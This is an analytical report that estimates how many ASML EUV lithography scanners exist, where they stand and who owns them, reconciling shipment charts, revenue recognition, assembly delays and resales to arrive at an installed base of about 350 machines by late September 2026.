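# Counting the world's EUV lithography scanners: how many exist, who owns them and where they are

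## What is being counted, and why

An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanner prints the patterns of microchips on silicon wafers using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Chipmakers use EUV scanners for the finest layers of their most advanced processors and memory chips. The Dutch company ASML makes every EUV scanner on the market. ASML reports how many it sells each year, and chipmakers sometimes announce the arrival of one, but nobody publishes a full list of their locations, so outsiders have to estimate. The estimate depends first on when a scanner starts to count, because it can be on order for years and under assembly for months before it prints chips for sale.

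### What an EUV scanner does

A factory that makes chips, or fab, builds them up layer by layer. For each layer the wafer first receives a light-sensitive coating, the resist. The scanner projects the pattern of that layer onto the resist from a master copy called a mask, shrinking it on the way, and later steps etch the pattern into the material beneath. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, gives the rule that governs how small the printed features can be, the Rayleigh criterion:

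CD = k₁ × λ / NA

The smallest feature a scanner can print is CD = k₁λ/NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (the numerical aperture) describes how well the optics gather and focus it, and k₁ is a factor for the optics and the process. For the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, which still print most layers, λ/NA is at best 193/1.35, or about 143 nanometres. It is 41 nanometres for an EUV scanner with an aperture of 0.33 (Low-NA) and 25 for one with 0.55 (High-NA). With k₁ near 0.32, the EUV figures become 13 and 8 nanometres, the resolutions given in Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*.

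The short wavelength also makes the machine hard to build. A tin plasma emits the light, and mirrors carry it to the wafer because lenses would absorb it. The mask is also a mirror. Larry Melvin, an engineer at the chip-design software company Synopsys, told the trade journal Semiconductor Engineering that a scanner has six mirrors and that each absorbs roughly 40% of the light. Six reflections therefore leave a little under 5% of it (0.6⁶). The resist needs a certain dose of energy per square centimetre, so the amount of light that reaches the wafer limits how many wafers a scanner can process in an hour.

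Chipmakers accept all this because the alternative, making the finest layers with DUV scanners, is worse. A DUV scanner can print those layers only by multiple patterning, which splits one layer over several exposures. According to Tom's Hardware, 7-nanometre processors need up to 34 patterning steps with DUV, compared with nine with EUV. Makers of DRAM, the working memory of computers, adopted EUV later, for the same reason. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors in July 2026 that single EUV exposures were increasingly replacing multiple patterning in DRAM (transcript in Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026)).

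ASML is the only seller of EUV scanners because a newcomer would have to reproduce most of its development work and supply chain before selling anything. ASML describes EUV as the result of a 20-year effort, and the machines depend on projection optics from the German firm Carl Zeiss SMT and on a long chain of other suppliers. The nearest alternative, a machine from the Japanese company Canon that presses patterns into the resist mechanically, handles 80 to 100 wafers an hour with a minimum line width of 14 nanometres, but no major chipmaker has committed to using it to make processors in volume. The monopoly makes a census easier because one company's accounts cover every machine.

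### The models and their buyers

There are nine EUV scanner models to consider in a census. ASML dates its NXE platform from 2013, which excludes the NXE:3100, a pre-production machine from 2010 with a smaller numerical aperture than its successors. The three oldest models were used mainly for development, and in practice they processed fewer wafers an hour than the NXE:3400B's 125.

| Model | First shipped | Aperture | Wafers per hour | At a dose of (mJ/cm²) |
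|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3100 | 2010 | 0.25 | below 125 | – |
| NXE:3300B | 2013 | 0.33 | below 125 | – |
| NXE:3350B | 2015 | 0.33 | below 125 | – |
| NXE:3400B | 2017 | 0.33 | 125 | 20 |
| NXE:3400C | 2019 | 0.33 | 170 | 20 |
| NXE:3600D | about 2021 | 0.33 | 160 | 30 |
| NXE:3800E | 2024 | 0.33 | 195 at first, 220 from 2025 | 30 |
| EXE:5000 | 2023 | 0.55 | 110 | 50 |
| EXE:5200B | 2025 | 0.55 | 175 | 50 |

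The hourly wafer ratings are not directly comparable between models because they assume different exposure doses. The specifications reproduced in Environmental Expert's *ASML Veldhoven* give the NXE:3600D a lower rating than the NXE:3400C it replaced, but at a higher dose. ASML says the 3600D is 15% to 20% faster at the same dose, which would put the 3400C at roughly 133 to 139 wafers an hour at the 3600D's rated dose. The High-NA ratings assume a still higher dose.

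A machine's rating can also change after delivery. The NXE:3800E began shipping in March 2024 at 195 wafers an hour. ASML then raised the specification to 220 and carried out field upgrades, meaning new parts or software for machines already at customers' sites. (Fouquet gives 230 in the same annual report.) An early 3800E may therefore print about 13% more wafers an hour today than when it arrived. A census used to assess chip output has to record each machine's model and upgrades as well as the number of machines.

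Few organisations can afford an EUV scanner. Tom's Hardware puts the price of an NXE:3800E at roughly $180 million and an EXE:5200B at about $380 million. Semiconductor Engineering names five companies that use EUV in high-volume production: TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea, and Intel and Micron of the United States. Rapidus, a Japanese consortium, has installed an NXE:3800E and plans volume production from 2027. A few research centres also have scanners, including imec in Belgium and a publicly funded centre in Albany, New York.

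### The states of a machine

"How many EUV scanners exist?" has several correct answers, depending on the point in its life at which a machine starts to count.

The earliest point at which a scanner could be counted is when it is ordered, but a count of orders would include years' worth of scanners that have not been built. In July 2026 ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that orders came close to covering all Low-NA output for 2027 and that many had arrived for 2028. By October some customers already wanted to order for 2029 and 2030, according to trend.at's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026). ASML also reports new orders in euros, so the figure does not directly give a number of machines. This measure, net bookings, includes all system orders for which ASML has accepted written authorisation, plus adjustments for inflation (ASML, 2025).

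A shipped machine leaves the factory in pieces and is not installed in any useful sense until it has been assembled. According to Intel, as reported by Tom's Hardware, the EXE:5200B came in 250 crates and took 250 engineers six months to assemble.

ASML counts a machine as recognised when it books the revenue, which can be well after shipment. In its results for the last quarter of 2021, ASML explained that it speeds up delivery by skipping some of the testing in its own factory and leaving final testing and formal acceptance to the customer's site. It can't recognise revenue from these fast shipments until the customer has accepted the machine. In that quarter ASML shipped 12 EUV systems and recognised revenue on 11, according to Statementdog's transcript of the earnings call, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2021 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

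The press often mixes up the two figures. Tom's Hardware writes that ASML "shipped" 48 EUV systems in 2025, but the *Financial performance* part of ASML's annual report gives 48 as the number recognised. The two figures may differ by a single machine in a quarter, but the gap can grow over a period of fast shipments. Anyone who adds machines shipped in one year to machines recognised in the next will count some twice or miss them.

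An installed scanner may also not be in production yet. ASML sent its first High-NA scanner to Intel in December 2023, and the two companies finished assembling it in Oregon in 2024. Intel completed acceptance tests on the successor model in December 2025. ASML did not announce until July 2026 that Intel was using High-NA scanners for processors it sells, the first company to do so (*High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product*, 2026).

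The number of High-NA scanners at the end of 2024 depends on whether one counts orders, shipments, machines recognised as revenue or machines in commercial production. Early that year, ASML told Reuters that it had taken 10 to 20 orders. ASML reported in its fourth-quarter results that by December it had shipped a third machine to a customer and recognised revenue on two. None was printing chips for sale.

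Among the older Low-NA machines, too, far more were installed than were heavily used, at least for a time. In slides presented at a lithography conference, ASML (2023) counted the NXE systems that exposed more than half a million wafers in a calendar year: one in 2020, 15 in 2021 and 51 in 2022. ASML had recognised revenue on 42 EUV systems in 2021 alone, so 51 was not much more than one year's sales. Half a million wafers a year is about 1,370 a day, which an NXE:3600D could expose in under nine hours at its rated speed. The machines below this threshold were not necessarily idle, since some had been installed for only part of the year and others were old or used for research. The figures suggest that a count of machines "in production" would depend heavily on the threshold chosen.

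There is almost no public information about idle machines. ASML attributes part of its 2025 growth in service revenue to certain customers using its machines more, but it gives no figures.

Probably few EUV scanners have been retired so far. ASML estimates that about 95% of all the systems it has sold in 30 years are still in use. That figure is only a loose guide, because it covers every kind of lithography machine, and most are far simpler than an EUV scanner. It also doesn't show changes of owner. Many customers sell machines they no longer need, and ASML refurbishes some of them. ASML (2026) reports sales of used systems separately from new ones, with five used and 86 new systems of all types sold in the second quarter of 2026. A census also has to separate them, because a resold machine is not an additional one.

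This report counts the installed base, meaning machines that stand assembled at customers' sites, less those that owners have scrapped or ASML has taken back. It includes machines at research centres, idle machines and machines awaiting formal acceptance, but not machines still in crates or on order. We chose this measure because only an assembled scanner can print chips, whether or not its owner is currently using it. Nobody publishes the installed base, so we have to estimate it from shipments and recognised sales, correcting for the time that assembly takes.

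### Four levels of knowledge

The installed base can be counted worldwide, by owner or by site. An outsider can get close to the world total from ASML's accounts. Counting by owner is harder, because ASML breaks down its sales by region and by type of chip but does not name the customer for each machine. Counting by site is harder still, because the large chipmakers run several fabs and have little reason to tell competitors how many scanners each one holds.

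The most detailed level is a list of serial numbers, with an owner and a location for each. ASML services and upgrades the machines, so it must have something close to such a list, and each chipmaker knows these details for its own machines. A baseline registry would be a verified version of that list as of a starting date.

Counts at each level can be added up to give the coarser ones, but not the reverse, and an error that is harmless at one level can matter at a finer one. If Intel moved a scanner from Oregon to Ireland and the move went unrecorded, the world total and Intel's total would still be correct, but the counts for both sites would be wrong. A total can also be right by accident, if one machine is missed and another is counted twice. Serial numbers would reveal both mistakes.

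### Who wants the count

Investors mostly want totals, and mostly future ones. In July 2026 ASML put its Low-NA capacity for the year at around 65 machines, planned to add 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. Both increases together would bring capacity to about 110 machines (65 × 1.3 × 1.3). According to *ASML gains after Q2 beat, raises 2026 outlook on AI chip demand*, Morgan Stanley took this figure as a sign that orders would stay strong. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that demand had exceeded ASML's expansion plans by October.

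People who plan chip production, both at chipmakers and at the companies that buy from them, need more detail than a world total. They need to know how many machines of each model each company has, and ideally which fab they are in. New fabs in Arizona, Texas and Ireland compete for the same scanners, and a finished fab without them cannot make leading-edge chips.

The most demanding users of a count are those who propose international limits on AI computing power. The leading AI chips from Nvidia and AMD come from production lines that depend on EUV, and the scanners are attractive to monitor because they are few, enormous and all from one supplier. Anyone who knows how many there are and where they are can estimate the maximum number of these chips the world could make. An agreement between governments that distrust each other would probably need a count for each site, and eventually the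 serial number of each scanner.

A census of EUV scanners limits plausible estimates of the supply of leading-edge chips, but it is a much weaker guide to the supply of older kinds that can also run AI. ASML has never sold an EUV scanner to China, yet the analysis firm TechInsights found that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had produced 7-nanometre processors for Huawei with DUV machines and multiple patterning. The process is slow and its yields are uncertain.

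## Adding up the machines ASML has shipped

ASML's results do not include a running total of EUV scanners, so a world count has to start from an older total and add later sales. The best starting point is a chart by ASML engineers in *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023), which shows the cumulative number of machines shipped, quarter by quarter, up to March 2023. The chart covers the NXE:3400B and later models but leaves out the three oldest models.

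| Year | Total by end of March | June | September | December | Shipped in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 31 | 38 | 45 | 53 | 26 |
| 2020 | 55 | 62 | 76 | 85 | 32 |
| 2021 | 92 | 102 | 115 | 127 | 42 |
| 2022 | 136 | 150 | 163 | 181 | 54 |
| 2023 | 190 | – | – | – | – |

The chart's figures are consistent, since the increase from one December to the next equals the yearly total printed beside it. The 26 machines shipped in 2019 also imply that ASML had shipped 27 before that year.

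Deliveries were uneven from quarter to quarter. ASML shipped 32 machines in 2020, including two in the first quarter and 14 in the third. Multiplying one quarter's shipments by four would have given an annual estimate anywhere from eight to 56.

### What the chart counts

The chart labels the machines as shipped, which can be checked against ASML's earnings calls. On the call for the first quarter of 2021, ASML (2021) reported nine EUV machines shipped, but the chart's total rises by only seven, from 85 to 92. The difference matches the two new machines that ASML agreed to buy back that quarter, after one customer's plans slipped, and ship to another customer later in the year. The chart apparently subtracts the two machines when they are returned and counts them again when they ship to the second customer, which is the right treatment for a census.

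That quarter alone does not prove that the chart follows shipments, because ASML also recognised revenue on seven machines. Of the nine machines shipped, ASML had not yet recognised revenue on one, which had skipped its factory test. It did recognise revenue on a machine from late 2020 that had passed its tests at the customer's site. The buy-back reversed two earlier sales (9 − 1 + 1 − 2 = 7).

In later quarters, the number of machines shipped differs from the number on which ASML recognised revenue, and the chart matches shipments each time. In the third quarter of 2021, ASML shipped 13 machines and recognised revenue on 15 (ASML 2021), and the chart rises by 13. In the last quarter of 2022, it shipped 18 and recognised revenue on 13 (ASML 2023), and the chart rises by 18, from 163 to 181. So 181 is the number of machines that had left the factory by the end of 2022, minus those that had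 been returned.

### Fast shipments and double counting

In 2021 the gap between the number of machines ASML had shipped and the number it had recognised as revenue was never more than one or two. It widened in 2022 because chipmakers were short of capacity and asked for fast shipments, which ASML can book as sales only after the customer accepts the machine. ASML shipped 54 EUV scanners in 2022 and recognised revenue on 40.

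Putting the chart and the earnings calls together gives the number of machines that had left the factory but not yet appeared in sales:

| Period | Shipped, less returns | Recognised | Still waiting at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | – | – | 1 |
| First quarter 2021 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Second quarter 2021 | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Third quarter 2021 | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Fourth quarter 2021 | 12 | 11 | 1 |
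| January to September 2022 | 36 | 27 | 10 |
| Fourth quarter 2022 | 18 | 13 | 15 |

Two of the recognised figures were calculated by subtracting the rest of the year's machines from the annual total, giving nine of 42 for the second quarter of 2021 and 27 of 40 for early 2022. The table assumes that only one machine was waiting at the end of 2020, the one ASML mentioned on its call. If there were others, every figure in the last column would be higher by that number. The figures could not all be lower, because the one for September 2021 is already zero.

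ASML's figure for delayed revenue supports the estimate of 15. In its 2022 results, ASML (2023) reported that fast shipments had delayed around €3.1 billion of revenue into 2023, across machines of all types. Dassen told analysts to assume an average price of €165 million to €170 million for an EUV scanner. At that price, 15 scanners would account for about €2.5 billion, and DUV machines for the rest. Even if the whole sum had come from EUV scanners, there would have been no more than 19.

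Extending the chart by adding ASML's 2023 sales to the 181 would count these 15 machines twice, because they had left the factory by December 2022 but the revenue came later. The gap for 2022 alone is 14, and the fifteenth machine is left over from 2021. Starting from the more recent figure of 190 makes the error larger. ASML shipped nine more machines between January and March 2023, and the full-year sales may include all of them, so up to 24 machines would be counted twice.

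Someone who starts from a total of recognised machines and then adds a later year's shipments will make the opposite mistake and miss the machines that had shipped but not yet been recognised at the changeover. The safest method is to use one measure throughout and correct for the other at the end.

ASML's accounting could also change. Dassen said in January 2023 that the company was asking customers to accept the full risk of a machine at shipment, after more limited testing, which might let it book the revenue immediately. This would move some machines into a different period's sales without changing how many exist.

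### Sales since 2022

ASML's later annual figures cover only machines whose revenue has been recognised, so the count has to switch to that measure at the end of 2022. Subtracting the 15 machines still awaiting recognition from 181 leaves 166. Later sales can then be added without counting any machine twice.

| Period | Low-NA | High-NA | All EUV | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2022 | 166 | 0 | 166 | 166 |
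| 2023 | 53 | 0 | 53 | 219 |
| 2024 | 42 | 2 | 44 | 263 |
| 2025 | 44 | 4 | 48 | 311 |
| First half of 2026 | 29 | 3 | 32 | 343 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | not separated | not separated | 17 | 360 |

The annual figures come from ASML's accounts and are firm. The fall from 53 machines in 2023 to 44 in 2024 is real, not a result of accounting. ASML attributes it to several chipmakers postponing new fabs, which delayed EUV deliveries in particular. Without the correction for fast shipments, the total at the end of 2025 would be 326 instead of 311.

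The figures for the first half of 2026 come from ASML's *Statutory Interim Report 2026* (2026), which lists unit sales by technology but does not separate the first quarter from the second. ASML prepares this report under European accounting rules and its annual figures under American ones, which could shift a sale from one period to another. That did not happen here. The report gives net sales of €18.1 billion and 170 lithography machines sold, the same totals as ASML's two quarterly results under American rules.

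The figure of 17 for the third quarter is the weakest in the table. It comes from the Hungarian technology news site HardverFokusz.hu, whose *Rekordot döntött az ASML 2026 harmadik negyedévében* (2026) does not say how many of the 17 were High-NA. But it agrees with ASML's forecast for the year. In July ASML (2026) expected its EUV business to grow by about 45% in 2026. At the average price of €235 million from the first half of 2025, the 48 EUV scanners of that year were worth roughly €11.3 billion, and 45% more is about €16.3 billion. ASML had booked €7.9 billion of that by the end of June 2026. The remaining €8.4 billion would pay for about 34 machines at the average price of the first half of 2026, or 17 in each of the two remaining quarters. The calculation is too rough to confirm the exact number, but a figure such as 10 or 25 would have been hard to reconcile with the forecast.

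The quarter ended on 27 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *ASML Reports €11.66 Billion in Q3 Net Sales* (2026). By then, ASML had recognised revenue on about 360 EUV scanners of the NXE:3400B generation or later, including at least nine High-NA machines.

### Used machines and revenue estimates

The running total could still count some resold machines twice, because ASML's unit figures for the first half of 2026 combine new and used systems, but this cannot have happened often. ASML sold 17 used systems of all types in that half-year, for a total of €269 million. A new Low-NA scanner cost €231 million on average. In the first half of 2025, ASML sold 13 used systems for €290 million. Each of these totals could include one used EUV scanner, or perhaps two if they were old and cheap, and quite possibly there were none.

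Counting units is still much safer than working backwards from revenue, as outsiders sometimes do when revenue is all they have. ASML's Low-NA sales in the first half of 2026 came to €6.7 billion. At the price Dassen gave in early 2023, that would be about 40 machines, but the actual number was 29 because newer models cost more. Upgrades can also change system revenue without changing the number of machines. ASML says its many field upgrades of the NXE:3800E in 2025 shifted a substantial part of its EUV system revenue into the service and upgrades category.

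News summaries can add errors. According to Particle.news' *ASML Posts Q3 Beat, Raises Outlook on EUV Strength and High‑NA Progress*, ASML sold nine EUV systems in the third quarter of 2025, one of them High-NA, for €3.6 billion, or roughly €400 million each. That price is implausible, because in the first half of that year ASML received an average of €233 million for a Low-NA machine and €274 million for the one High-NA machine it sold. The €3.6 billion is probably the value of new EUV orders.

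The count of nine for the third quarter of 2025 is more consistent with ASML's other figures. ASML recognised 25 EUV scanners in the first half of that year and 48 in the whole year, which leaves 14 for the fourth quarter. Two of those 14 would have to be High-NA machines to reach the year's total of four, and ASML (2026) reported two for that quarter.

### The target for 2026

ASML's target of about 65 machines for 2026 covers only Low-NA scanners. Using it as the total for all EUV scanners would give an undercount of several machines, since ASML recognised revenue on three High-NA machines in the first half alone.

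By the end of September, ASML had recognised sales of at most 46 Low-NA machines in 2026, and fewer if some of the 17 in the third quarter were High-NA. For sales as well as shipments to reach 65, it would need to recognise at least 19 more in the last quarter. That would be slightly more than the 18 it shipped in the last quarter of 2022, the busiest quarter on the chart.

ASML's targets deserve more weight when they were set closer to the year they cover. In April 2021 the company planned a capacity of around 55 EUV machines for 2022, and it shipped 54. In January 2023 it planned to ship around 60 that year and recognised revenue on 53, though the number shipped may have been higher. The long-range plans were much less accurate. In November 2022 ASML told investors that it would have capacity for 90 Low-NA machines a year by 2025 or 2026. It recognised revenue on 44 in 2025, and its target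 for 2026 is 25 below the planned capacity.

Part of the problem is that ASML may have the capacity to build 90 machines in a year when its customers have fabs ready for only half as many. The capacity plan had already appeared on the conference slides as a plan to ship 90 machines a year. Filling gaps in the count with such plans would soon make it far too high, so this census uses only the current year's target, and only for the months that ASML has not yet reported.

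### The world total

The 360 machines recognised by 27 September 2026 are close to a minimum for the number shipped. They exclude shipped machines that were still on their way to customers, being assembled or awaiting acceptance on that date, and ASML has not said how many of those there were.

Some machines were almost certainly waiting. High-NA machines take months to assemble, and one was still waiting at the end of 2024. Demand in 2026 was also strong enough to give chipmakers the same reason to ask for fast shipments as they had in 2022. If very few machines were waiting, a resold scanner or two in the sales figures could bring the true total just below 360, but this seems unlikely.

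The upper limit is harder to set. Fifteen shipped machines were waiting to be recognised as revenue at the end of 2022, and ASML expected fast shipments to delay a similar amount of revenue past the end of 2023. If it shipped all 60 machines it had planned for 2023 and recognised 53, the number waiting would have grown to 22. For that many to be waiting in September 2026, ASML would have had to keep the number near its peak for almost three years, so 20 is a generous allowance.

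ASML had shipped between about 360 and 380 EUV scanners by late September 2026, not counting the three oldest models. A reasonable single estimate is 370, but based on the accounts, 365 or 375 is almost as likely. Most of the uncertainty comes from the machines awaiting revenue recognition, and the rest from the third-quarter figure, which could be off by a few machines in either direction.

If ASML meets its 2026 target of 65 Low-NA machines, the total would rise from the 311 recognised by the end of 2025 to 376. High-NA machines would add three if ASML sold no more after June, or six if the second half matched the first. With an allowance of up to 20 for machines that were already waiting when the year began, the total at the end of 2026 would be about 380 to 400.

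### Why old totals survive

A total of "fewer than 200" was correct in the spring of 2023, when the chart showed 190 machines. ASML planned around 60 shipments that year and had made nine by March. To meet that plan, it would have had to ship about 17 machines a quarter from then on, and the total would have passed 200 by the summer. Today a count of 200 would leave out nearly half of the machines.

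Such a figure could remain in use because the 2023 chart provides a ready-made total from ASML itself, while updating it requires several sets of accounts and the correction for fast shipments. The summary slide of Maas and colleagues also makes the number look more complete than it is. It gives 190 systems shipped as evidence that the NXE installed base is growing fast, without repeating that the chart begins with the NXE:3400B. A reader who copied that line would leave out the older machines and treat every shipped machine as an installed one.

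Newer totals go out of date just as quickly. At the 2026 shipment rate, a total correct at the start of a quarter is about 17 machines too low by the end, so a world total needs a date as well as a definition.

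## From machines shipped to machines in place

ASML had shipped about 370 EUV scanners by late September 2026, give or take 10. That total leaves out the development machines built before 2017, some of which may still run. It includes machines still in crates or half assembled, and perhaps a few that their owners have scrapped. Correcting for these gives the installed base. The largest correction is for machines not yet fully assembled, and it changes from quarter to quarter.

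### The development machines

WikiChip, a semiconductor reference site, lists 21 machines of the three oldest NXE models. It also lists two demonstration tools that ASML had shipped by 2006, one to imec and one to the research centre in Albany.

| Model | Shipped | Number | Light source | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration tools | by 2006 | 2 | 2 watts | – |
| NXE:3100 | from 2010 | 6 | 10 watts | up to 10 |
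| NXE:3300B | 2013–2014 | 8 | 40 watts, later 80 | up to 50 |
| NXE:3350B | 2015–2016 | 7 | – | – |

The last number may be six. Cutress (2020), in *TSMC*, an article for the hardware site AnandTech, gives four shipments for 2016 where WikiChip has five. Cutress also counts 71 machines worldwide by mid-2020, including the NXE:3350Bs but not the 14 older NXE machines. Anyone using a total from those years therefore needs to check which model the count starts with.

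The performance targets for these machines were modest. In October 2014 the trade site Optics.org reported in *ASML* (2014) that ASML had recognised the sale of two EUV systems after customers showed they could process 500 wafers in 24 hours. An NXE:3800E can process that many in under two and a half hours at its rated speed.

WikiChip does not say which of the old machines still run, but we can estimate how many were still in the field in mid-2019. WikiChip Fuse's *SEMICON West 2019* (2019) reports 50 EUV systems in the field that July, not all of them fit for volume production. AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* reports that 38 NXE:3400Bs had been installed by the second quarter. That leaves 12 older machines, so at least nine of the 21 were already out of use or back at ASML.

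The subtraction works only if both figures count machines in the same way, and they probably do. AnandTech describes 38 machines as installed, which is also the total shipped by June 2019 in the chart by Maas and colleagues. Seven of those had left the factory that quarter, and some were surely not yet reassembled. So "installed" seems to have meant only "shipped", and other published counts of installed machines may have the same flaw.

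Seven more years have passed since then. A research centre may keep an old scanner for experiments that don't need speed, but a chipmaker has good reason to replace it with a faster one. Anywhere from none to 12 could still be in place, so this census adds six, the midpoint.

### From the factory to the fab

ASML normally assembles each scanner twice, as Patel and Koch (2025) describe in *High-NA is Here (for R&D), EUV Cost, Pattern Shaping Gaining Share*. Engineers first build the machine at ASML's main factory in Veldhoven, the Netherlands, and test it against the specifications agreed with the customer. They then take it apart, ship it and reassemble it in the customer's fab.

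The second assembly is slow. AnandTech's reporters learned on a visit to the chipmaker GlobalFoundries in early 2018 that turning the delivered parts into a calibrated machine took up to six months. Cutress wrote in 2020 that some chipmakers had EUV machines waiting to be installed.

Fast shipments move work from ASML's factory to the customer's fab. In the most extreme case, the first High-NA scanner, ASML and Intel skipped both assembly and testing at the factory and first tested the complete machine at Intel's site in Oregon. A scanner shipped this way leaves the factory earlier but probably takes longer to become usable after it arrives.

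Six months may be too long for an ordinary Low-NA machine today, since the large chipmakers have now installed dozens. At the end of 2022, about 15 machines were waiting for customers to accept them and ASML was shipping six a month. The backlog therefore equalled two and a half months of shipments, which suggests a shorter time than six months. Two and a half months is more likely to be too short than too long, because the 15 left out crated machines that had passed their full factory tests. But some of the 15 may have been fully assembled and waiting only for final tests, and this census counts such machines as installed.

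The number of machines in transit or under assembly is roughly the number shipped per month times the delay in months. The current rate comes from HardverFokusz.hu's figure of 17 machines sold in the third quarter of 2026. For later years, *ASML gains after Q2 beat, raises 2026 outlook on AI chip demand* reports that BofA Securities forecast 88 EUV shipments in 2027 and 105 in 2028.

| Delay | September 2026 | During 2027 | During 2028 |
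|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 17 | 22 | 26 |
| 4 months | 23 | 29 | 35 |
| 6 months | 34 | 44 | 53 |

A delay of four months is a reasonable middle value, and it implies that about 23 scanners had been shipped but not yet assembled in late September 2026. With the same delay, that number would grow by half by 2028 because ASML would be shipping more. A shortage of finished clean rooms or installation engineers would raise the number further.

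This correction overlaps with the uncertainty in the number shipped, because most machines that had shipped but not yet appeared in ASML's sales would still be in crates or under assembly. If the true total is 380, more machines probably have to be subtracted from it. The installed base would be close to the 360 machines that ASML had recognised as sales if every unassembled scanner was a fast shipment, and 17 to 34 lower if none was.

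The early High-NA machines are few enough to follow one by one. ASML had completed six by 23 July 2025, according to *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner* (van Gerven, 2025). Intel had two in place, and TSMC and Samsung had one each. A fifth was in a laboratory in Veldhoven that ASML runs with imec. The sixth had shipped, almost certainly to Intel, and was still being assembled. ASML had therefore shipped five machines to customers, of which four were assembled on site, and had recognised three High-NA sales in its accounts by the end of June.

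The laboratory machine is not part of the installed base because it is on ASML's own premises, and ASML's sales figures probably exclude it too. Even so, IBM used the laboratory for its work on the costs of High-NA, work that Patel and Koch describe.

### Resold, moved and scrapped machines

GlobalFoundries is the best-known case of a chipmaker that acquired EUV scanners and then gave them up. In August 2018 the company ended development of its 7-nanometre process and stopped competing to make the most advanced chips. It had two EUV machines for Fab 8, its factory in Malta, New York.

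Reports disagree on how many of its two EUV scanners GlobalFoundries had installed. Shilov and Cutress (2018), in *GlobalFoundries Stops All 7nm Development*, describe both as installed. IEEE Spectrum's *GlobalFoundries Halts 7-Nanometer Chip Development* mentions at least one, and Cutress wrote two years later that the company had installed only one. When it announced the halt, GlobalFoundries had not decided what to do with the machines and planned to consult ASML. Shilov and Cutress noted that the scanners needed special treatment, which made them unattractive to keep unless they were used heavily.

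Cutress reported in 2020 that GlobalFoundries had sold both machines, but a reader commenting on AnandTech recalled an interview in which the company's chief executive said it had sold one and returned the other to ASML for a reduced sum. The comment is weak evidence, but the difference matters for a census because a sale to another chipmaker changes only who owns the machine, while a return to ASML lowers the world total by one until ASML finds a new buyer.

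The shipment data may reflect such a return. WikiChip counts 28 NXE:3400Bs shipped in 2017 and 2018, while the chart by Maas and colleagues implies 27. The chart appears to subtract returned machines, as it did with the two that ASML bought back in 2021, so one return before the end of 2018 would explain the gap. But the company was still undecided in late August, so it would have had to act quickly. One of the two sources may instead be off by one.

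An ordered machine may also never be installed. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC ordered an EUV scanner, but as far as Cutress knew in 2020, US restrictions had prevented its installation.

Moving a scanner between fabs does not change the total in the long run. While it is in pieces, though, it is not part of the installed base, just like a new machine awaiting assembly. If a move takes as long as a new installation, three moves a year at four months each would keep an average of one machine out of the count. ASML's sales figures would not reflect these moves, because the owner has bought nothing new.

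Resales can be tracked only in part. ASML's quarterly figures for used systems do not list EUV scanners separately, and they may not include scanners that one chipmaker sells directly to another.

The only figure for scrapping is ASML's estimate that about 95% of all the systems it has ever sold are still in use. Most EUV scanners are too new to have worn out, and more than three-quarters of those shipped since 2017 left the factory after 2020. A 5% loss among the 53 machines shipped by the end of 2019 would be two or three machines. This census subtracts three, with a range of zero to five, for machines scrapped or taken back without a public announcement.

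### Field upgrades

A field upgrade raises a machine's output but doesn't change the number of machines. According to WikiChip, ASML delivered the first NXE:3400Bs with a 200-watt light source that owners could later upgrade to 250 watts. Two NXE:3400Bs in the same fab can therefore differ in output.

Upgrades and faster models also allow capacity to grow faster than the number of machines. On its earnings call in July 2025, ASML (2025) said that it had completed most of the upgrades that brought NXE:3800Es in the field up to full specification. It expected its advanced customers to add about 30% more EUV capacity that year than in 2024, with about the same number of systems. ASML recognised 44 Low-NA sales in 2025, up from 42 in 2024; a 30% increase would have meant about 55.

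Revenue is even more misleading, because ASML's service and upgrade sales have grown very large. They reached €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). For the first nine months they totaled about €8.5 billion, already more than in all of 2025. Dassen said in ASML's *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) that the third-quarter figure was €400 million above the company's forecast, mainly because customers wanted upgrades.

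At the average Low-NA price of €231 million, €3.29 billion would pay for 14 new scanners. That sum includes revenue from repairs, spare parts and work on DUV machines, and none of it adds a scanner to the installed base. Estimating the number of machines from ASML's total revenue would therefore give too high a count.

Using only system revenue can produce the opposite error. Part of what customers paid for a new NXE:3800E's performance appeared in the 2025 accounts as an upgrade, so dividing the remaining system revenue by the full price of an upgraded machine would give too few scanners.

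### The net installed base

The corrections for late September 2026 are as follows:

| Step | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped, NXE:3400B and later | 370 | 360 to 380 |
| Development machines still standing | +6 | 0 to +12 |
| In transit or under assembly | −23 | −34 to −17 |
| Scrapped or taken back without announcement | −3 | −5 to 0 |
| Resold or moved between customers | 0 | 0 |
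| Field upgrades | 0 | 0 |
| **Installed base** | **350** | **321 to 375** |

The count would reach either end of the bottom range only if every correction were wrong in the same direction, so 335 to 365 is more realistic. Better information on how long assembly takes would narrow this range more than any information about the old development machines, because each extra month of delay lowers the count by between five and six scanners.

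The midpoint of the projected range for shipments by the end of 2026 is 390, which implies about 20 machines shipped in the last quarter. With the same four-month delay, about 26 would still be in transit or under assembly at that point. The installed base would be about 367 (390 + 6 − 26 − 3).

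## Dividing the total among owners

About 350 assembled EUV scanners were at customers' sites in late September 2026. ASML does not name the buyers, so any count by owner relies on what chipmakers disclose and what people in the industry tell journalists. In March 2026 SK hynix announced the largest EUV order that any customer had made public. Even then, ASML said it could not comment on a customer's plans (Kim and Sterling, 2026, *SK Hynix to buy EUV scanners for 8 billion from ASML Korea*).

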